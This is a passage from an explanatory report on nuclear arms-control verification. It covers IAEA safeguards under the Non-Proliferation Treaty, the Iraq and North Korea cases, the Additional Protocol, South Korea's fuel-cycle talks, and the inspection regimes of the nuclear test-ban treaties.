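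The limits also affected civilian work, because solid-fuel rockets suit both missiles and satellite launchers. South Korea could not develop powerful ones for space until 2020. The Asia Business Daily's *Why Did the United States Hold Back Korea So Much?* argues that the guidelines restricted the country's space program for decades and interfered with its rightful autonomy. Because the two uses are hard to distinguish, a ceiling strict enough to prevent long-range missiles was likely to block some space rockets too.

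### South Korea's fuel-cycle talks

The United States still holds a separate veto over South Korea. The two countries' nuclear cooperation agreement, known as a 123 Agreement after the section of American law that requires one, restricts South Korea's ability to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. In November 2025 the two governments published a joint fact sheet in which the United States supported a path towards civilian enrichment and reprocessing, as well as nuclear-powered submarines for South Korea. The fact sheet also covered tariff concessions and $350 billion of South Korean investment in the United States.

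Formal talks opened in Seoul in early June 2026 (Park, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*, 2026) but made little progress. In September the governments were still discussing how to revise the 123 Agreement (The Korea Times, *US ambassador, Seoul's vice FM discuss implementation of summit agreements*, 2026). By November the talks on security cooperation had effectively stalled, and South Korea's National Security Office acknowledged that delays in the investment projects were holding them up. The security and investment commitments are not legally conditional on one another, but Ji (2026), in *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*, writes that they have become linked in practice. Ji also expected the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections to make both sides of the deal harder to deliver.

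South Korea has some leverage too. In October an American official in Seoul described its companies as almost mandatory partners in expanding nuclear power (Park, 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*). So far this leverage has not produced an agreement on enrichment or reprocessing.

### Dependence and consent

A skeptic could say that none of these governments chose freely, because West Germany was occupied, Japan needed fuel, South Korea needed missile technology, and all three relied on American protection. Their agreement would still be valid under treaty law, but a precedent based on dependence might be a poor guide to how a state that is able to refuse would act. Descriptions of South Korea's limits differ on whether it had a choice. The Strategist's *South Korea’s impressive force of cruise and ballistic missiles* describes the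 1979 missile agreement as "imposed" by the United States, while the International Crisis Group calls the limits "voluntary restraint".

The WEU offers a fairly good test, because its protocols put several countries under the same inspectors. France and Britain had far less reason than West Germany to accept them. Britain got its home territory excluded from the start and later kept the inspectors out of its depots on the mainland by arguing that they belonged to NATO. The treaty gave a majority of the council the right to set the size of any French nuclear stockpile on the mainland, but France refused to put its nuclear weapons under WEU supervision. West Germany, which had asked for its sovereignty and was still asking for changes to the lists, let the inspectors in. The comparison is imperfect, since France had nuclear weapons to hide and West Germany did not. It still supports the skeptic,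 because the states that could refuse inspection without losing much did so.

Tokai is evidence on the other side. Japan depended on the United States for both fuel and protection in 1977, and Carter opposed the plant, yet he let it open without the technical changes his negotiators had wanted. He could have refused, but his ambassador persuaded him not to damage the alliance by doing so. The dependence was mutual, which also helps to explain why the vetoes weakened while American protection continued. If protection alone had determined the terms, Washington could have kept the limits on South Korean missiles after 2021.

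What each government would have had without the agreement also matters. The occupying powers already controlled West German disarmament, so Adenauer exchanged a broad foreign power over his country's arms for a narrower one and gained a vote on how it was used. Japan had accepted the consent clause years before Tokai opened, and the dispute was over how the United States would use it. South Korea in 1979 is the hardest case to judge. It got technology it wanted, but the two governments kept their understanding secret, and a public record of the exchange does not show what Washington would have done if Seoul had refused.

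## Nuclear safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Almost every country without nuclear weapons has agreed to let foreign inspectors into its nuclear plants. The inspectors have much less power than the United States had over Tokai, because they can measure a plant's plutonium but cannot forbid the plant to run.

### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It defines nuclear-weapon states as countries that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, which are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The treaty does not require these five to accept IAEA safeguards. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, including material it produces itself.

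In return, the treaty recognizes every member's right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline. Members may sell nuclear fuel and specialized equipment to states without nuclear weapons only if safeguards apply, so a government that refuses inspection has trouble buying reactors. For many governments, the most valuable return was probably their neighbors' promise not to acquire nuclear weapons either.

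Under the earlier system, whose text is reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), inspectors checked only the particular reactor or fuel that a supplier had sold on condition of inspection, and a country could run an uninspected plant next door. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and still have agreements of this older kind. All three have nuclear weapons, though Israel has never confirmed it.

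The treaty's wide membership is weaker evidence of states' willingness to accept inspection than it looks, because several of the governments that most wanted bombs stayed out and many that joined had little or nothing to inspect. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 99 states had a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the usual procedures because the state has little or no nuclear material. West Germany and Japan are better tests because both had large nuclear industries and expected to compete with American firms for reactor sales.

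### West German and Japanese objections

In 1967, while the treaty was still being drafted, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to a rule that put safeguards only on states without nuclear weapons, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*. They objected partly on commercial grounds, because inspectors would see how German and Japanese plants worked while American and Soviet plants stayed closed. Critics in West Germany worried that inspectors from Communist countries would use their visits for industrial espionage, and that the Soviet Union would use the treaty to hold back West German research.

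The United States first responded by changing the draft treaty. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *The President's Trip to Germany (Chancellor Adenauer's Funeral), April 1967, Background Paper* (1967) describes West German suggestions that American officials put into the draft. The finished treaty requires that safeguards not hamper a country's economic or technological development. Its preamble also endorses the idea, promoted by researchers at Karlsruhe in West Germany, of tracking the flow of nuclear material with instruments at certain "strategic points". If the instruments were good enough, inspectors would have less reason to see the rest of the plant.

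The second answer came in December 1967, when President Johnson offered to share the burden by accepting IAEA safeguards on American nuclear activities, except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer, and France, the Soviet Union and China later followed. The American agreement, signed in 1977, took effect in December 1980.

These voluntary agreements have given the IAEA little to do. The weapon state lists the facilities it is willing to open, and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. The state may also withdraw material from safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Inspections can't prevent a state that already has nuclear weapons from acquiring them, so the agency spends little of its budget there. In 2024 it applied safeguards at ten selected facilities across the five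 states, according to a table from JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency. Worldwide, by its own count, the IAEA was working at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. Johnson's offer helped answer a complaint about fairness, but the commercial burden of inspections has remained very unequal.

West Germany still delayed signing. The National Security Archive's *West German Conservatives Feared Signing NPT Would Leave the Federal Republic “Defenseless”* recounts that Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger never approved the treaty and that Willy Brandt's government signed it in November 1969, soon after he took office. Japan signed in February 1970. Both countries waited to see the detailed safeguards rules before ratifying. West Germany ratified in 1975, after the European Community had secured a continuing role for Euratom, its own nuclear inspectorate. Japan sought treatment as favorable as the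 Europeans had received and ratified in 1976.

### What a comprehensive agreement requires

A committee of IAEA members negotiated the standard terms in 1970 and 1971, with West Germany and Japan taking part. The result, known by its document number INFCIRC/153, is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Each state signs its own "comprehensive" agreement on this model, which works roughly as follows:

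1. The state sets up a national system to account for its nuclear material and sends the IAEA an initial inventory. Uranium in mines and ore-processing plants is outside the system. Full safeguards begin once the material is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel.
2. The state describes the design of each nuclear facility before nuclear material enters it. From the design, the agency divides the facility into "material balance areas" and picks the strategic points where it can measure what passes through.
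3. The state reports additions and removals within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur. It also takes periodic physical inventories, measuring what is actually there.
4. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records, make their own measurements, take samples, and check seals and cameras. On routine visits they may go only to the agreed strategic points and the records. They usually give between a day's and a week's notice, though some visits may come unannounced.

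The accounting resembles a bank reconciliation. For each area the agency calculates:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30. Its books should show 110 kilograms. If the operators measure 109.5, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. The cause could be theft, measurement error or plutonium stuck in the pipes. Measurement error grows with the size of the plant. A plant that processes 2,000 kilograms a year and measures to within one percent has an uncertainty of 20 kilograms, which is enough for more than one bomb. Inspectors use seals and cameras partly to detect theft that this uncertainty could hide.

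Many of the clauses protect secrets. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. A state can keep sensitive drawings on its own premises for inspectors to study there. It can also ask for a special accounting area around a commercially secret process, so that the agency measures what enters and leaves without seeing what happens inside. This is an early form of managed access. A state can also reject individual inspectors, which partly addressed the German worry about Communist inspectors. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the agency's Board of Governors may take up the matter. The Board has 35 member governments, so a state under inspection answers to other governments as well as to the agency's staff.

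### How eight kilograms becomes an inspection schedule

The purpose of a comprehensive agreement is the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. INFCIRC/153 gives no numbers for either phrase, so the agency had to set them.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA's 2022 glossary sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235. For low-enriched uranium, which needs more enrichment before it can be used in a weapon, the figure is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

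How quickly the IAEA must detect diverted material depends on how long the state would need to turn it into metal bomb parts. The agency assumes the worst case, in which the state has already built the secret workshop and tested the other components. The detection goals below come from the IAEA's earlier glossary, from 2001, and apply to states where the agency has not ruled out undeclared nuclear activity.

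| Material | Estimated time to make bomb parts | Detection goal | Checks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month | 12 |
| Separated plutonium oxide | 1–3 weeks | 1 month | 12 |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months | 4 |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year | 1 |

A country with 80 kilograms of plutonium in spent reactor fuel has ten significant quantities. Anyone who wanted to use the plutonium in a bomb would first have to extract it from the highly radioactive fuel, so the detection goal is three months and inspectors need to check the fuel about four times a year. If the country reprocesses the fuel and stores the plutonium as oxide, the amount of plutonium stays the same, but the goal falls to one month and inspectors need to check about twelve times a year.

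INFCIRC/153 also limits the total amount of routine inspection. A state with one reactor has to accept at most 50 inspector-days a year for it. For a plant handling plutonium, the annual limit is 30 × √E inspector-days, where E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput in kilograms of plutonium, whichever is larger. The limit is never below 450. A plant handling 900 kilograms could therefore receive up to 900 inspector-days, and one handling 3,600 kilograms up to 1,800, so the limit allows less inspection per kilogram at larger plants.

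The goals are open to criticism even on the agency's own figures, because a government that took plutonium oxide the day after an inspection might have bomb parts before the inspectors came back. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* also argues that the significant quantities are about eight times too high, which would put the plutonium figure near one kilogram. If that is right, a government could take enough for a weapon while the agency still met all its targets. Such a theft would still be risky, because cameras and seals may reveal it sooner and smaller losses also leave traces in the accounts.

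More recently the agency has moved away from fixed schedules. It now works out how a particular state could get material for a bomb, estimates how long each route would take, and concentrates its inspections on the shortest and most sensitive routes. By mid-2025 it had used its latest method to prepare or revise plans for 45 states. For almost all of them, the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell.

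### Iraq's hidden program

Iraq exposed the main weakness of the 1971 rules. It had joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad, and reported none missing. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council found a large secret effort to enrich uranium by several methods. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that Iraq had not declared and that the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter.

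The accounting could show whether declared material was still there, as its designers intended, but Iraq's main program used undeclared material and buildings. The IAEA could in principle have demanded a special inspection elsewhere, but it had little information on where to look, and its members had not encouraged it to search.

Iraq also came close to testing the detection goals. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel for a bomb. Inspectors came about twice a year, and Iraq planned to work between visits. Bombing in January 1991 interrupted the plan before Iraq had extracted the uranium. Inspectors had found the fuel still in place in November 1990, so even an accurate inspection gave no warning of what the government meant to do.

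### North Korea refuses a special inspection

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. IAEA chemical analysis indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs showed two sites at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear center, that appeared to hold waste from the undeclared separation.

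In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites. INFCIRC/153 allows special inspections when the agency considers a state's information inadequate, and they can extend to places outside the strategic points. But the inspectors need the state's agreement to go in. If the state refuses, the Board can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to comply without waiting for arbitration. The Board did this on February 25 and gave North Korea a month to comply.

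On March 12, North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, which requires three months' notice. The Board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council, which asked it to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium program in return for oil and two reactors, but inspectors never got into the waste sites.

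That agreement broke down in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the treaty would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The other parties to the treaty have never agreed on whether North Korea legally left.

The agency had correctly detected a false declaration from a few samples, but it had no way to act on the finding, because that required pressure from the Security Council, and China opposed sanctions. Special inspections have remained very rare. Romania's new government invited one in 1992 to examine work done under its former dictator, but the agency did not demand one in Syria after Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in 2007. Directors general may well be reluctant to issue a demand that a government can publicly refuse.

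### The Additional Protocol of 1997

The agency first strengthened safeguards by using powers it already had. It asked states to report a new plant when they decided to build it, instead of shortly before nuclear material arrived. Inspectors also began swabbing surfaces in places they could already visit, to look for particles from undeclared work. Measures beyond those powers required new consent from each state.

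Besides Iraq, *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019) lists South Africa, North Korea and the Chemical Weapons Convention as background to the change. South Africa had dismantled its bombs before joining the NPT in 1991, and it later gave inspectors access well beyond what its agreement required so that they could check its account of the program.

In May 1997 the Board approved a model for an Additional Protocol, which a state may add to its safeguards agreement. A state that does so must also tell the agency about uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, research on the fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, and all the buildings on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to visit such places on 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' notice for another building at a nuclear site they are already visiting. These rules would have made the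 undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha much harder to use.

The protocol still does not let inspectors search anywhere at will. They may ask to take environmental samples outside nuclear sites and declared locations, but a state that cannot give access may try to satisfy them at a nearby place or by other means. States may also arrange managed access to protect safety, commercial secrets or information useful to bomb-makers, provided the agency can still resolve its questions.

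By June 30, 2025, 144 states had a protocol in force and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not. The agency draws a "broader conclusion" for a state when it finds no sign of diversion or undeclared nuclear activity. According to a statement by the EU (2026), it had done so for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. The EU calls the combination of these two instruments the current standard of verification. Brazil has long declined to sign a protocol, arguing that states without weapons should not keep taking on new duties while the weapon states keep their arsenals.

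The American version of the Additional Protocol, which took effect in 2009, has a national-security exclusion that lets the United States withhold information and refuse access wherever it decides an activity has direct national security significance. Ordinary managed access requires a state to help answer the inspectors' question in some other way, but this exclusion lets the United States keep them out altogether. No state without nuclear weapons has an equivalent right.

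### Brazil's screens and the naval-fuel exception

Brazil had another reason to be wary of wider access. It already accepted inspection by a joint agency with Argentina, through which the two countries inspect each other, according to Hiroshima for Peace. In 2004 it was preparing to start an enrichment plant at Resende using centrifuges its navy had developed. It put panels around the centrifuges and refused to let IAEA inspectors see them, saying it had to protect its technology. Some outside experts suspected that the panels hid a design copied from abroad.

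The two sides agreed late that year that Brazil would keep the centrifuges covered but let inspectors see more of the pipes and valves around them. Inspectors can still measure the uranium going in and coming out, and they can use the piping to check whether someone has rearranged the centrifuges to produce weapons-grade material. But the covers make it harder to estimate the plant's capacity, and therefore whether it could be enriching undeclared uranium.

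Safeguards have a larger gap when a state uses nuclear material for a military purpose other than explosives. The NPT forbids bombs but not nuclear-powered submarines. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 lets a state take material out of safeguards for such a use, after telling the agency and promising not to make weapons from it. The state and the agency must agree on how long the material will be exempt and how the state will report on it, and the state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity. But the agency's agreement may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". Safeguards apply again once the material returns to peaceful use.

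No state has yet used the exception. Australia would be the first, for submarines from the United States and Britain. The submarines' reactors run on weapons-grade uranium, and a single core may contain many significant quantities. But the core would arrive sealed inside the reactor, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. Brazil plans to make its own low-enriched fuel for a submarine and is negotiating under a similar clause in its joint agreement with Argentina and the IAEA. Its fuel would go through more stages in Brazil, so it matters more at which stage safeguards stop. In June 2026 the EU noted that the IAEA was still consulting with states planning naval reactors.

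The precedent is as much a risk as either country's intentions. A government that wanted a bomb could announce a submarine program and legally remove highly enriched uranium from inspection, perhaps for years. How much the agency is allowed to verify in Australia and Brazil will probably affect what it can ask of later applicants.

### What the IAEA cannot forbid

Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) describe safeguards as essentially a verification system. A state may carry out any peaceful activity that it declares and opens to safeguards, including reprocessing and even enrichment to weapons grade, unless it has separately promised not to.

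INFCIRC/153 also limits inspectors' daily work. They may not run any equipment or give orders to a plant's staff, so they must ask the operator to do anything they want done. They must avoid delaying a plant's construction or operation, and they may not hold up a shipment of nuclear material while they examine it.

The IAEA's 1957 statute goes further, letting the agency approve the designs of facilities in projects it assists and the methods for reprocessing their spent fuel. The agency can also require a country to deposit surplus plutonium with it. INFCIRC/153 kept the power to examine designs but left out the power to approve. The governments that negotiated that document therefore already had a model of outside approval and chose not to apply it to their whole nuclear industries. Suppliers such as the United States kept most of the power to refuse, through bilateral consent rights over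 the fuel they sold.

When the agency cannot verify that a state's material is still in peaceful use, the Board can report this to the Security Council and all IAEA members. It can also cut off the agency's assistance to the state and suspend its membership privileges. None of these steps gives inspectors access to a site the state has closed to them. In November 2026, Iran was still keeping inspectors out of an enrichment plant, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

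### The treaty in 2026

The NPT has 191 parties, counting North Korea. They hold a conference every five years to review the treaty, and the eleventh ended on May 22, 2026, after four weeks, without an agreed document. It was the third failure in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four drafts, and the last dropped many of the first draft's stronger passages on disarmament.

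The immediate dispute was over Iran. The last draft had cut a long passage on Iran's safeguards breaches to one bracketed paragraph, which included the statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States blamed Iran for blocking consensus. Iran's delegate replied that two nuclear-armed countries had attacked Iran and were misusing the conference. Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure to references to Iran's program that Washington insisted on.

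The parties extended the NPT indefinitely in 1995, so it does not need a review conference to renew it, and a state's comprehensive safeguards agreement remains in force for as long as the state belongs to the treaty. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The failure does show how little the parties now agree on, and the next conference is not due until 2031.

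The agency still carries out inspections on a large scale. In 2025 it conducted nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, collected nearly 1,000 samples and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. Guinea and Somalia brought comprehensive agreements and Additional Protocols into force in 2026.

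## Nuclear test bans and on-site inspection

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five nuclear-weapon states open facilities to inspectors only if they choose to. Talks on limiting nuclear tests began in 1958 and raised the harder question of whether outsiders could check these states' weapons programs.

### Three inspections or seven

An explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect far away. An underground explosion can leave its debris sealed in the rock, so in the 1950s and 1960s foreign governments had to rely mainly on seismometers. These could detect the shock but could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, especially when the shock was small. An inspector at the site could look for better evidence.

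A state could also cheat by setting off a bomb inside a large enough underground cavity, which makes the shock much weaker, an effect called decoupling. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that the effect was real but that its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and containment. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters emphasized how hard it would be.

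The United States wanted the right to visit a set number of suspicious sites each year. According to Time, the Soviet Union proposed three inspections a year in August 1960, against an American suggestion of 20, but withdrew the idea in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, reversed that position in a letter to President Kennedy on December 19, 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Time reports that by February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, while the Soviet Union would accept only two or three.

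Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt a government should tolerate; neither came from seismology. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that even officials within the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections they needed. Suppose that 70 unexplained tremors occurred in the Soviet Union in a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors choosing sites at random would have a one-in-ten chance of reaching it with seven visits, and about one in 23 with three. Good evidence about which tremors to investigate would have improved the odds far more than four extra visits. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so a compromise of five inspections might not have produced an agreement.

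In July 1963 Khrushchev signaled that he would accept a test ban that excluded underground tests, which ADST (2016), a collection of interviews with American diplomats, describes as the alternative the Western powers had long favored. Talks began in Moscow on July 15 and took ten days, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on August 5, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but the signatories kept developing weapons through underground tests, which outsiders had no right to inspect.

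### The 150-kiloton limit of 1974

Eleven years later, on July 3, 1974, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow. It capped each underground test at 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

The limit was high because the American defense secretary, James Schlesinger, wanted it to be. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the director of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Overnight, word came from Washington that Schlesinger insisted on at least 150, and the Americans raised their proposal before the Soviets could answer. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of the three limits.

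The treaty also delayed its limit for almost two years. Both countries could test new warheads in that time, and American explosions ranged from about two to seven times the future limit. The director of Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, later testified that these tests had provided enough data for the warheads of two new missiles and for a new bomb.

Both governments said they were observing the limit from 1976, but neither ratified the treaty until 1990. Jimmy Carter withdrew it from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban instead. Ronald Reagan's administration said the United States could not measure Soviet tests well enough, and repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

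The accusations turned on a calculation. Analysts averaged the strength of the seismic waves at several stations and converted it into explosive power, or yield, with a formula of this form:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for local geology

The constants came from past explosions of known yield, mostly in Nevada. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, but the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan does not, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal in Kazakhstan. The Nevada formula would therefore overestimate Soviet yields. The United States had already seen a large error of this kind in 1965, when it set off an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska and the formula put the yield at 300 kilotons.

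In 1977 the scientific panel advising the Air Force's monitoring service accepted that estimates of Soviet test yields needed a correction, but it chose one about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating the tests. Legal tests near the 150-kiloton limit could therefore look like violations. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but no more than random error would produce if the Soviet Union was complying.

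American officials also misdescribed the error when they told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300. They based this on the "factor of two" uncertainty they attributed to the method, meaning that 95 percent of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a one-in-40 chance of reading 150 or lower, and a government planning to cheat could not count on a low reading. Analysts could also reduce random error by combining different types of seismic wave. With *n* independent methods, each uncertain by a factor of two, the combined factor is 2^(1/√n), which is about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three.

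### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

Reagan wanted to replace distant seismometers with an American system called CORRTEX. A crew lowers an electrical cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. The method requires the testing country to let a rival's technicians work beside its bomb. It is useless against secret tests, because a crew has to install the cable beforehand.

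At the end of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to try out their verification methods at each other's nuclear test sites. The first explosion was in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and the second was at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on September 14. The White House said the Nevada test was meant to help the two sides agree on how to verify the 1974 limit on the size of underground tests (Reagan Library, 1988). Both teams brought their own monitoring equipment to both explosions, according to *Lab-to-Lab*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

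The Nevada results embarrassed the Americans. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine collected, CORRTEX measured the American bomb at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic equipment had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. American specialists had called that equipment unreliable. American officials said the test was within the limit, and they were probably right, since CORRTEX had a claimed error of about 30 percent. The same allowance for error would have cleared the Soviet tests that Washington had called likely violations.

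After the Semipalatinsk test, the White House said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and not intrusive, and that the Soviet Union should accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The American government refused to release the yield of the Soviet explosion, although Soviet officials had reportedly agreed to its release, so outside scientists could not use it to compare the methods.

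The experiment led to new verification rules, including measurements at the other side's test site. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and it took effect that December.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that verification was never the main obstacle, and that American officials who wanted to keep testing promoted CORRTEX because negotiating over it took up time that might have gone toward a complete ban. Paine was a participant in the dispute, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had installed seismic stations around the Soviet test site in 1986. But a former Pentagon official who opposed a test ban described the same strategy in 1988, and the administration's conduct fits it. In 1987 the White House complained that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet soil, yet it rejected a plan in Congress for 12 American seismic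 stations there, which the Soviet Union seemed willing to accept.

The Soviet government had become more open to monitoring. Its Academy of Sciences had allowed the private stations in 1986, and by the early 1990s a joint program with American universities had at least ten stations working across the former Soviet Union.

### The comprehensive ban and its monitoring network

Negotiations on a ban covering every nuclear explosion began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva that decides by consensus. The technical work was much further along than the politics. The Group of Scientific Experts had spent two decades testing ways for countries to pool seismic data, and in March 1995 it gave the conference a report on its fortieth session. Daley credits the group with developing ideas that negotiators later put into the treaty.

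The protocol, which appears in the U.S. State Department's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world.

| Type of station | Number | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | Ground shocks, with data sent continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | Ground shocks, with data sent on request |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles, and at 40 stations radioactive gases |
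| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |

The host country owns and operates each station, and every party can see all the data. This gives small countries information that only the largest powers could once gather. An international data center in Vienna filters out events that look natural, but it does not rule on whether a country has broken the treaty. The network can reliably detect all but the smallest test explosions, according to Open Nuclear Network (2024).

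### How inspectors would reach a suspected test

If the data look suspicious, any party can ask for an inspection of the place where the event occurred. The treaty text, published by the CTBTO (2023), the organization in Vienna that is preparing to enforce the ban, sets out the procedure:

1. The accusing state submits its evidence, which may come from the international network, from its own satellites and other lawful national monitoring, or from both. The accused state has 72 hours to explain.
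2. An Executive Council of 51 elected member states decides within 96 hours of the request. Inspectors go only if at least 30 members vote in favor.
3. The team arrives within six days of the request. It may have up to 40 people, except while drilling, and none may be a citizen of the accusing or accused state.
4. The team reports within 25 days of the vote, and the inspection continues unless a majority of the Council votes to stop it. It can last 60 days, and the Council can add up to 70 more. Drilling for samples needs a separate majority vote.

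The deadlines are short because aftershocks die away and some of the most useful radioactive traces decay quickly. The search area can be up to 1,000 square kilometers in size and 50 kilometers across, which allows for uncertainty about where the event took place.

The 30-vote rule is stricter than it sounds because an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so 22 members can stop an inspection by declining to support it. The accuser and the accused may speak but not vote. If both sit on the Council, the accuser needs votes from 30 of the other 49 members, or 61 percent. No country has a veto, however, and even a permanent member of the Security Council could keep inspectors out only if 22 members withheld their support.

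CTBTO's *On-site inspection* describes an inspection under these rules as effectively a challenge inspection, and a state has no right to refuse one. The IAEA's special inspections, by contrast, need the state's agreement. A government could still physically block the team, and the parties could then suspend its treaty rights, recommend collective measures or take the matter to the United Nations.

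The treaty balances this power with managed access, much as the Additional Protocol does. An inspected state may close off part of the area, but not to hide a violation, and it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that no test took place there. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods, use only the techniques the protocol lists, and return material that proves irrelevant. A state can reject individual inspectors only before it receives notice of an inspection. It can also turn away an observer from the accusing country, but the inspection report will record the refusal.

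A government that makes a frivolous or abusive request may have to pay for the preparations, and the Council can suspend that government's right to request inspections. These protections matter to nuclear-armed states because the area around a suspected test may contain unrelated military sites. The inspectors' only task is to establish whether a nuclear explosion took place and, if possible, who was responsible. They have no mandate to examine weapons laboratories or approve other weapons research.

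### The 44 required ratifications

None of this procedure is in force, because the treaty takes effect only after 44 named states have all ratified it. They are the states that took part in the Conference's 1996 session and appeared on IAEA lists of countries with nuclear power or research reactors. They include every country that had nuclear weapons or seemed able to build them, so no important state would be bound while a rival stayed out. But the requirement also lets any one of the 44 keep the treaty from taking effect.

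India was one of the states whose ratification the treaty required, and it objected to the treaty as a whole. It wanted the nuclear-weapon states to commit to disarming by a fixed date, and it argued that a ban on explosions alone would let them keep improving their weapons in laboratories. It also resented the clause requiring its ratification, which was included after it had said it would not join. The Acronym Institute, which followed the talks, reports that the United States, Britain and France refused to describe limits on weapon development as an aim of the treaty, though they reluctantly accepted such limits as a consequence. India's criticism was therefore largely accurate. The institute also says that India weakened the bargaining position of other non-aligned states by insisting on its own text.

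Because India could block consensus in Geneva, supporters took the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on September 10, 1996. The United States signed first, two weeks later. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

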